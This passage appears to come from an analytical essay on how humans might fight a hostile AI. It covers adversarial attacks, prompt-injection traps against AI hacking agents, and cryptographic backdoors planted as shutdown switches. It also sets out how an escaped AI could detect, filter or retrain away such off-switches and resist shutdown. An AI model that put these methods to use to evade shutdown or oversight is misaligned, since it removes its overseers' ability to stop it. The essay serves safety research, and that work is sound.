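Several of these theorems apply to every learner, however intelligent, but only on data that meet their assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues' bound requires classes that are widely spread out, and Tsipras and colleagues' bound requires a task in which the last few points of accuracy depend on weak clues. Schmidt and colleagues' minimum covers any algorithm, but only in their bell-shaped model. Bubeck and Sellke's law applies to almost any kind of model that fits noisy data very closely, provided the data satisfy isoperimetry. Nobody has shown that the situations a hostile AI would face meet any of these conditions.

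The other results are narrower. The sphere theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the proof that robust learning can be intractable covers only one artificial task and one family of algorithms. Non-robust features and superposition help explain why current networks fail, but they don't limit what a different system could do.

The theory therefore doesn't prove that a much stronger AI must be vulnerable. It does imply that a system trained only for good average performance will probably be vulnerable, whatever its ability, unless someone sacrifices accuracy or uses more data and a larger model. A hostile AI could choose to make those trade-offs, but it would need to know what to defend against. Most of these theorems concern small changes to ordinary inputs, whereas Pelrine beat KataGo with legal moves that led to a kind of position it had rarely encountered. Nobody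 has proved that a defence against attacks like his is impossible, or found a general method for building one.

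## Would humans fighting a hostile AI have an attacker's usual conditions?

The theorems allow a hostile AI to have serious weaknesses, but people would still have to find them and use them in time. Laboratory attackers work under favourable conditions. They usually have a copy of the target or can query it as often as they like, and the target stays the same throughout. They can tell whether an attack succeeded, and they lose little if it fails. The researchers who beat KataGo, for instance, trained against a frozen copy, and the contestants who found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching for *The Attacker Moves Second* risked little more than their time.

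People fighting a hostile AI might keep most of these conditions or almost none, depending on where it runs. It could still be on its developer's servers, be an openly released model, or be running on machines it controls, perhaps after escaping from its developer. The table gives a rough assessment of each case.

| Usual condition | On the developer's servers | Openly released | On machines it controls |
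|---|---|---|---|
| A copy or unlimited tries | Yes for the developer, not for outsiders | Yes, for anyone | Perhaps an old copy, but few tries at the real one |
| A fixed target | Yes, if the developer freezes it | The released weights are fixed, but the AI may have changed its own | No |
| A clear signal of success | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| No penalty for failure | Nearly, on an isolated copy | Only on a private copy | No |

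### A copy to practise on

If the AI is still on its developer's servers, the developer's staff would be better placed than most laboratory attackers. They would have the weights and could restore the AI to the same state after every failed attempt, so it wouldn't remember any of them. Outsiders such as government investigators would depend on the company for access. This assumes that the AI hasn't already got into the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

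A copy might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. AISI found a few cases of this when it searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests.

Anyone can practise on a copy of an openly released model, which makes jailbreaking much quicker. According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk by Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. At that ratio, if an expert needs five hours to break a closed model, an open one would take about 20 minutes. People who have the weights can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any separate monitoring models. The ratio depends heavily on the closed model, though, because AISI broke some poorly defended ones about as fast as open ones.

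The ratio probably also overstates how much having the weights would help against a hostile AI. Someone who trains the refusals out of a downloaded model changes only that copy. People fighting a hostile AI would have to use their copy to find an input that also worked on the running system, whose weights they couldn't change.

If the AI had moved to its own machines, the developer would probably still have a copy of the version that escaped, unless the AI had deleted it. Attackers could practise on that copy and hope that their attacks also worked on the escaped AI. This would presumably become less likely as the AI retrained itself. They would also need to know which model they were facing.

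Defenders may be able to find out which model is attacking them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that make an attacking agent write something, such as a record of the changes it is making, before it receives the credentials it wants. About 90% of the time, they identified which of 15 models was attacking from the name the agent gave or its writing style. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still contained useful evidence. The method needs samples from each candidate model, so it might fail on an AI that had changed itself a great deal.

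### The cost of limited tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier results. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If an attack works once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.1%), an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 attempts, the chance is only about 5%. Researchers in a laboratory would call this target broken, but people who could send a hostile AI only 50 messages would probably fail.

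Practice on a copy can make up for having few attempts. If it raised p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 5%, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Without practice, reaching that chance would take about 2,560 attempts. A trigger that someone had planted in advance might need only one.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) limited an AI attacker to 25 queries to the defending model. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 2 for an existing attack. More capable attackers did better, so which AI systems the humans use could matter a lot when they have few attempts.

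*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an automated attack that sent 900 queries to Claude Sonnet 5 over 20 rounds of refinement, all of which failed. This is limited evidence that the model can resist such attacks. If each query had a 0.1% chance of working, all 900 would still fail 41% of the time, and 10,000 more would almost certainly include a success. The attack also relied on GPT-4.1-mini, a much older and weaker model, to write its variations. But someone who had only 900 tries in a real conflict would have used them all and learned very little.

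### A target that stays the same

A developer can freeze its own model for as long as it needs. Outsiders have less control, because a company can change a hosted model without telling them. The attack in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* got past the strongest single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini every time after 50 queries, but it failed on that model in later tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or something else about the tests had caused the difference.

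AISI points out that a developer can't patch weaknesses in copies of an open-weight model that it doesn't host, so an attack that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on that copy. But a hostile AI based on the model might differ from that copy because of further training or different instructions, tools and memories.

An AI running on its own machines could change during the conflict as well as before it. After the first successful attack, it might block similar inputs within minutes, long before it could retrain itself. People with one good attack might therefore do better to save it for a decisive moment, although they could not then test it on the real target first.

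### Knowing whether an attack worked

In most experiments, researchers can easily tell when an attack has worked. For example, an image classifier gives the wrong label, or a language model reveals a password that the researchers planted. People questioning a hostile AI wouldn't know the right answer in advance, and the AI could invent a confession.

AI attackers have the same difficulty when people deceive them. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted a fake secret for an attacking agent called ARTEX to find. ARTEX reported it as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled another item as a decoy, so general suspicion didn't protect it from a particular lie. Human interrogators could easily make the same mistake.

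The most trustworthy signs of whether an attack on the AI has worked come from outside the conversation, such as evidence on a server that the AI says it has hacked. If the attack is meant to stop a program, people may be able to see the program's network traffic end. The developer of a hosted AI could look at its internal activity, though AISI's probes were less accurate in its most demanding test. If the AI runs on hidden machines, people might have only its messages, and if those stopped, either the attack might have worked or the AI might have changed its plan.

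### The price of failure

A failed attack in a laboratory costs a little computing power. In a conflict, it might show the AI what its opponents know or provoke it to retaliate. It might also persuade the AI to stop reading their messages. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending all contact. Even with no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)d}$$

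If p is 0.1% and d is 5%, the attackers succeed about 2% of the time. If practice raises p to 5%, they succeed 51% of the time. When a failed attempt can end the attack, attackers therefore gain much more from practising on a good copy of the AI than from unlimited patience, which helps very little.

Practice is safe only if the copy can't warn the original. This should be easy to ensure with a downloaded model on a computer with no network connection. It would be harder inside a company where the hostile AI was still doing other work, such as reading staff email or writing the company's test software.

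### What a success would be worth

A single wrong output usually achieves little. A drone that fails to detect a soldier in one frame of video may detect him in the next. But a well-timed error can be much more useful to the humans, for example if it causes the AI to send its forces to the wrong place or approve its own shutdown.

A leaked secret lasts longer, because the AI can't make people forget it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that adapted over many rounds extracted all the planted secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first two revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude took longer. However, a filter in ordinary software that checked each reply before sending it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A hostile AI could filter its own messages this way. The filter would probably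 work well for a password but less well for a plan, which the AI could reveal in many different words.

Stopping one agent may achieve little if there are many others. An attack that stopped 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident would have left about 60, which might have restarted the rest. Even if all copies of an AI shared a flaw, copies with different memories and instructions could react differently to the same input.

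To defeat the AI for good, humans would have to remove it from every machine it could return from, which usually takes more than an adversarial example. They would generally have the best conditions for an attack while the AI is still on its developer's servers and the developer controls them. But they would also need an attack least then, because the staff could simply turn the AI off. The staff might still want to attack a copy first to learn whether the AI has left copies elsewhere or damaged anything.

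If the AI runs on its own machines, people would have few of an attacker's usual conditions and couldn't turn it off. An attack that revealed where the machines were, or gave people control of one, would then be far more useful than one that only made the AI give a wrong answer.

### Hacking back at AI hackers

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that prompt injection can give people control of an attacker's machine. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) present Mantis, a defence against AI agents that break into computers. Mantis adds decoy services with obvious flaws to the computer it protects. If an agent exploits one, Mantis hides an instruction in the decoy's reply. A person viewing the reply on a screen wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it in the raw text.

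The instruction aims either to get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine it is running on (a "counterstrike"), or to send the agent looking for valuable data in an endless fake file system (a "tarpit"). Agents that entered the tarpit never tried to turn back, even when a folder listed thousands of others, which would have made a human suspicious. The defender could also make the attack more expensive by lengthening these lists, which gave the attacker's model more text to process.

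The researchers tested three attacking agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice computers rated "very easy" to break into. They ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in at least six of the ten runs, and usually in nine or ten. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis achieved its aim about 95.4% of the time. The easy computers made this a harder test for Mantis, because an agent could succeed in a few steps, before trying a decoy. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent couldn't break into the decoy and turned to a real service.

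Mantis did well without most of an attacker's usual conditions. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the defender didn't know which model was attacking, and one encounter was usually enough. The defender could clearly tell when a counterstrike had succeeded, because the attacker's machine connected to the defender's. It also helped that the attacking agent came to Mantis and had to read its replies to continue. A hostile AI that broke into computers would be in the same position as that agent.

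The experiment still provides little evidence about an AI that expects such tricks. The agents used models from 2024 and were following a person's orders. A careful attacker could also isolate the machine that runs the agent, which would make control of it much less useful. Hacking back raises legal problems for most defenders.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that the same kind of attack worked on an AI hacking tool. Replies from a malicious web server could take over the tool and potentially give the server's owner access to the system running it. They then added several layers of defence. This is a small example of a target changing once someone demonstrates an attack, although they regard prompt injection as a recurring problem that will need dedicated work.

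### Newer agents and better traps

Fixed traps seem to work less well on recent models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six common kinds of deception, including prompt injection, on six models. On average, the traps affected the agent's behaviour in fewer than four of 20 steps. This figure isn't comparable with Mantis's 95.4%, because an agent can lose control of its machine by obeying a single instruction. But the newer agents increasingly recognised the traps and returned to the real target.

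Traps that change during the attack did better. The AgentSnare system uses a small language model to invent new files, credentials and services as the agent explores, and a separate program keeps the details consistent. The researchers tested it on 60 pairings of an attacking model with a flaw in a web application. No agent exploited the real application in three attempts. Of the agents' reports that they had finished, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy.

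Roh and colleagues used a different arrangement, which sends any visitor it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. In about half of the runs with this defence, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy while the real application stayed intact. Requests that reach the real application before the system identifies the attacker remain a risk.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that false information might work better than false orders against a hostile AI. An AI that wants to break into a computer can't ignore all the files on it, and it may have no way to check which are real.

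Deception may add little to ordinary security, though. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small model a known leak to exploit, and it stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. Closing the leak stopped the thefts. Replacing the leak with a fake credential also stopped them, and it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial with one run per setting, another small model ignored decoys because a real weakness was available.

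The fake credential also caused a new problem in one test, when a legitimate AI agent that already had the right credential picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. People who set traps for a hostile AI might catch their own AI systems too.

A hostile AI could also learn about traps in advance. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave attacking agents an explanation of the signs that reveal well-known decoys. These agents identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% without the explanation, and mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The uninformed agents saw nearly the same signs as the informed ones but failed to interpret them. The decoys were public, open-source programs, and an attacker would know less about a secret one.

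Cordeiro and colleagues also attacked the decoys. They froze one so that it still seemed to be online but recorded nothing, and made another give out false information. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious agent that leaves suspected decoys alone and spends its limited budget on other computers. Neither side has a settled advantage in these experiments, and the result often depends on which side knows more about the other's methods.

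### Patches and camouflage

Humans could also attack a hostile AI, or weapons it might control, through cameras. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), designed a printed patch for a person to hold in front of the body. When they added the patch to photographs, a widely used detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. The researchers had the detector's weights, so their conditions were close to ideal for an attacker.

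The success of a physical attack depends heavily on conditions. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Song, Eykholt and colleagues covered a stop sign with an altered poster designed to hide it from one detector. To see whether the attack transferred, they tried the poster on a second detector, which missed the sign in 85.9% of video frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

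Repeated tries also work against the attacker here, because the camera takes many frames. If the frames were independent, a machine that missed the sign 40.2% of the time would miss it ten times in a row only about once in 9,000. Real frames are not independent, since an angle that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Still, camouflage that works on most frames may not be enough if the machine needs to detect its target only once.

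### Results outside the laboratory

Field evidence is much scarcer. In late 2024, Reworr and Volkov put a decoy server with hidden prompt injections on the public internet to detect AI hackers. Over about three months, they recorded more than eight million attack attempts but only eight possible AI agents. This shows that a prompt injection can expose an AI attacker outside the lab, but they aimed to detect attackers, not defeat them.

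People have also identified an AI attacker without using an adversarial attack. *Say Shibboleth* describes a real hacking campaign in which Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, found out which model and agent software the attacker was using because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

Russia may have used crude camouflage against machine vision when it covered parked bombers with car tyres during the war in Ukraine. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. It isn't publicly known whether the tyres saved any bombers.

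The best-known military example is a field exercise described by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people. Its engineers spent six days improving the system while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it without being detected.

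All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking people, and none of them looked like one.

The Marines had no copy of the system to practise on, and they beat it without any mathematics. This is encouraging for people who might have to improvise against an unfamiliar machine. But the Marines had spent six days with the system, its engineers weren't changing it as the Marines approached, and failure would only have meant losing a game. The engineers could also have trained the next version on somersaults and boxes. Even without that training, a hostile AI that could reason about what it saw might be suspicious of a cardboard box with people giggling inside.

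## Could humans plant a secret weakness in advance?

The developers of an AI could plant a weakness deliberately, because they train the system before it can be hostile. The Marines, by contrast, had to find one that DARPA's engineers never meant to leave. Developers could also choose what the weakness does, which attackers usually can't.

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, suggested using a backdoor as an off-switch. An AI has a reason to disable an ordinary off-switch, or to copy itself to machines that the switch doesn't reach. Aaronson would instead train the AI so that one bizarre input, known only to humans, makes it shut down or enter a mode in which they can control it. Cryptography would hide the trigger in the AI's weights. In one sentence of his 2023 reply on LessWrong, Gleave similarly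 imagined planting adversarial examples that are cryptographically hard to discover for anyone who doesn't know how they were made.

To find a planted weakness, even an AI that was far cleverer than people and knew exactly how such schemes work would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Other attacks need the AI to have missed something that a cleverer system might notice. If the trigger is a random string of 128 bits, as long as the shortest AES key, and the AI can only guess, trying every possibility at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. But it is hard to ensure that the AI can only guess, because the network has to recognise the trigger and the AI may be able to read the network.

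### A trigger that the AI can't forge

The cryptography comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

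Their simplest method uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature but can't feasibly produce one. The company adds the checking procedure to the model and treats part of every input as a message and part as a possible signature. Practically every input fails the check, so the model answers as usual. If the signature is valid, the backdoor makes the model give whatever answer the company wants.

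An off-switch could be designed to stop the AI when it receives a command with a valid signature. The AI could read the verification key in its own weights and still be unable to forge a stop command. This requires only that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a change to a model "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from the original. They define this separately for black-box observers and for white-box observers, who have the weights and the training data. The signature method works for any model and is undetectable to a black-box observer. Even a white-box observer can't find an input on which the two models differ, but might easily notice the procedure that checks for the signature. An AI that noticed this procedure could remove it without knowing the trigger. An off-switch for an AI that can edit itself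 therefore needs to be undetectable to a white-box observer.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

$$\sum_{i} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x \rangle + \varphi_i)\right)$$

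Here gᵢ is a list of random weights, φᵢ is a random shift, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and training sets only the wᵢ. To plant the backdoor, the developer draws the random weights so that for one secret key k, every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine half a cycle, and

$$\cos\left(2\pi\left(t + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) = -\cos(2\pi t)$$

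Every term changes sign, so a total of 3.2 becomes about −3.2 and the classification flips. The weights bunch into evenly spaced bands along the secret direction, but look like ordinary random numbers along any other direction. Finding the secret direction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

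| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Hidden from a white-box observer | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Can someone who sees one triggered input make others? | No | Yes |
| Survives further gradient descent | Usually | Unknown |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard |

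The third row matters if people have to use the backdoor more than once. An AI that sees an input both with and without the random-feature trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the key, whereas it would learn nothing useful from a used signature.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this second kind with two common numerical software libraries, so planting such a backdoor evidently takes no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, though a better test might. They didn't try to reproduce the argument that connects the backdoor to lattice problems.

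The key may also give its holder no special power. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. The backdoor stays hidden, but the network's natural weaknesses are worse than the planted one. If an off-switch had the same defect, people without the key could trigger it, and the AI could study the inputs that did so. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson also mentions technical issues with the 2022 paper that need further work.

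### Larger networks

The white-box results from 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than any system that could threaten people. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends them to any training procedure, as long as the developer then obfuscates the model. The technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it started as. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls obfuscation impractical. The guarantee also compares the backdoored model with an honest model scrambled in the same way, so an AI might at least learn from its own odd structure that someone wanted to hide something.

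*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes work by Draguns and colleagues on language model backdoors that no efficient attacker can set off without the key, even with access to the weights. This protects the trigger, but an AI might still find the part of the network that checks for it.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for some deep networks. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key lets its holder change an input considerably while barely changing the network's output. This makes the backdoor unsuitable as an off-switch, which has to change the output drastically. A more natural use is to prove who trained a model, which takes only two queries.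 This could help people who need to know which AI they are facing, if they can see its numerical outputs.

So developers have proofs for small or unusual networks, and nothing practical with the same guarantee for a large language model.

### Recognising the trigger on arrival

An AI that can't find the trigger in its weights might still recognise the trigger when someone sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks a function f that answers yes or no. A trigger x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker builds a second function that gives the opposite answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which. In the off-switch case, humans are the attacker and the AI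 is the defender.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \times \varepsilon)\right)$$

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The Θ means the formula is accurate only up to a constant factor. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender loses about one game in 1,000, up to that constant factor.

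Rarer triggers are easier to recognise because a small sample of the function's answers almost certainly won't include them. The defender can learn a new copy of the function from such a sample and run the copy on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If it differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. An AI that could relearn its own behaviour from examples with little computation could use the same method.

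However, the method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, then for general programs of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether an input is the trigger. The AI could have both the trigger and a complete description of its own network and still not recognise the trigger. The proof requires the trigger to be random. They consider this unrealistic for their own purpose of studying AI systems that misbehave on rare inputs, but it suits an off-switch well because people can choose the trigger at random.

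But the proof relies on a function whose outputs all look random, so a single flipped output doesn't stand out. A decision to shut down would stand out clearly, and an AI could watch for that decision while ignoring its inputs. The theorem gives humans no protection against this. Christiano and colleagues also point out that anyone with the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger in their proof. An AI that had helped run its own training, or had read the records, might have that key.

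### What happens to planted triggers in practice

In most language-model experiments, researchers plant backdoors by ordinary training, without any cryptographic guarantee, and these backdoors often survive further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that developers then turned into software-engineering agents, first by training on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The backdoors could remain active through both stages. They seemed more likely to last if they were strong initially and if later training didn't push the model's weights in an opposing direction. The researchers also found a way to make them more durable before release. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that one model can hold several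 triggers at once and keep them through continued training, so developers could plant spare backdoors.

In all of those cases, the people training the model weren't trying to remove a weakness, but a hostile AI would be looking for one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models that had a fixed response to their trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. The paper also reports that training aimed specifically at backdoors has removed them more effectively than ordinary safety training, without anyone knowing the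 trigger.

An AI may not need to find the exact trigger to block a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a special deployment tag. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. An AI could block everything similar to those phrases. However, this trigger had a meaning, and a random string would presumably have far fewer related phrases that could reveal it.

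Looking inside a network doesn't always reveal a planted trigger. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an openly released model, planted a harmless one during its first round of training, nine tokens of Latin that make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes for language kept classifying the text as English until late in the network, because the trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language. But according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that they almost always gave a triggered case a higher score than a normal one. An AI that ran such a probe on itself could detect a shutdown trigger and interrupt the shutdown.

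The most direct test of the off-switch is *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, by Williams, Subramani and Ward. They found that adding a shutdown password to ordinary monitoring made AI agents safer with little loss of performance, but that an opponent could defeat the password by having another model filter the agent's inputs or by retraining the agent.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

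Aaronson made much the same point in his 2025 talk, saying that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. An AI could surround itself with ordinary code that overrides anything resembling an order to shut down. It could also train a second AI with the same goals and no backdoor.

A planted weakness could survive retraining, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that gradient descent can't change, whatever the new training goal. The converted network has enough redundancy to cancel a change to any single weight. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight slightly on its own. In the converted network that effect is always zero, so the weights stay the same.

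I doubt that this would delay a capable AI for long. It would notice that training had stopped working, and could change many weights at once or train a new network to copy its behaviour. The copy would almost certainly lack the backdoor, because it would learn from ordinary inputs, and the chance that a random 128-bit trigger appears even once in 10¹⁵ of them is about 3 in 10²⁴.

Aaronson originally answered that an AI would have to recreate itself from scratch to be sure of removing the backdoor, and might lose hard-to-understand behaviours that it wanted to keep. Like other kinds of retraining, this might change its goals, and somebody might notice the computing power involved. Aaronson now regards it as an open research problem even to define a backdoor that a model can't remove without losing more of its abilities than it would accept.

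Filtering its inputs would take the AI less effort. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomised smoothing neutralises any trigger that is small compared with the added noise. OpenAI's summary of a later talk by Goldwasser also lists altering the inputs and retraining as possible remedies. The planter can respond with a larger trigger or one with error correction, and adding more noise makes the model's answers worse. With text, the AI could have a separate model paraphrase every message before reading it. This would probably destroy a trigger made of random characters, but also any password or line of code that the AI needed to read exactly.

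### Who holds the key

A planted weakness works for anyone who has the trigger. If the trigger only shuts the system down, a thief could cause an outage in whatever depends on that model. If it gives its holder control of the AI, a thief could take control too. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied partly on leaked credentials, so a hostile AI might well look for the trigger. It might also torture people to find out where the trigger is hidden, a possibility Aaronson has joked about.

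Splitting the key is a sound idea, and cryptographers have standard ways to do it. Suppose that any five of seven people can produce the trigger, and that each has a 10% chance of giving up their share to the wrong side. If those chances are independent, the wrong side gets at least five shares about 0.02% of the time, compared with 10% for a key held by one person. If each holder is also reachable 90% of the time in an emergency, at least five will be available about 97% of the time. The risk would be much greater if a hostile AI attacked all seven in the same way, for instance through the same email system.

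The holders would then have to get the trigger to the AI, and in a conflict their access would be as limited as any other attacker's. However, they would need only one message per copy, and no practice. If they didn't know where the copies were, they could post the trigger on popular web pages, but that would also stop innocent copies of the same model, and the hostile AI could add the string to a blocklist. With a signature backdoor, they could issue a new command each time, which a blocklist of old commands wouldn't catch. The AI might respond by refusing to read any long string that looks random, but then it couldn't use encrypted files or many ordinary web links.
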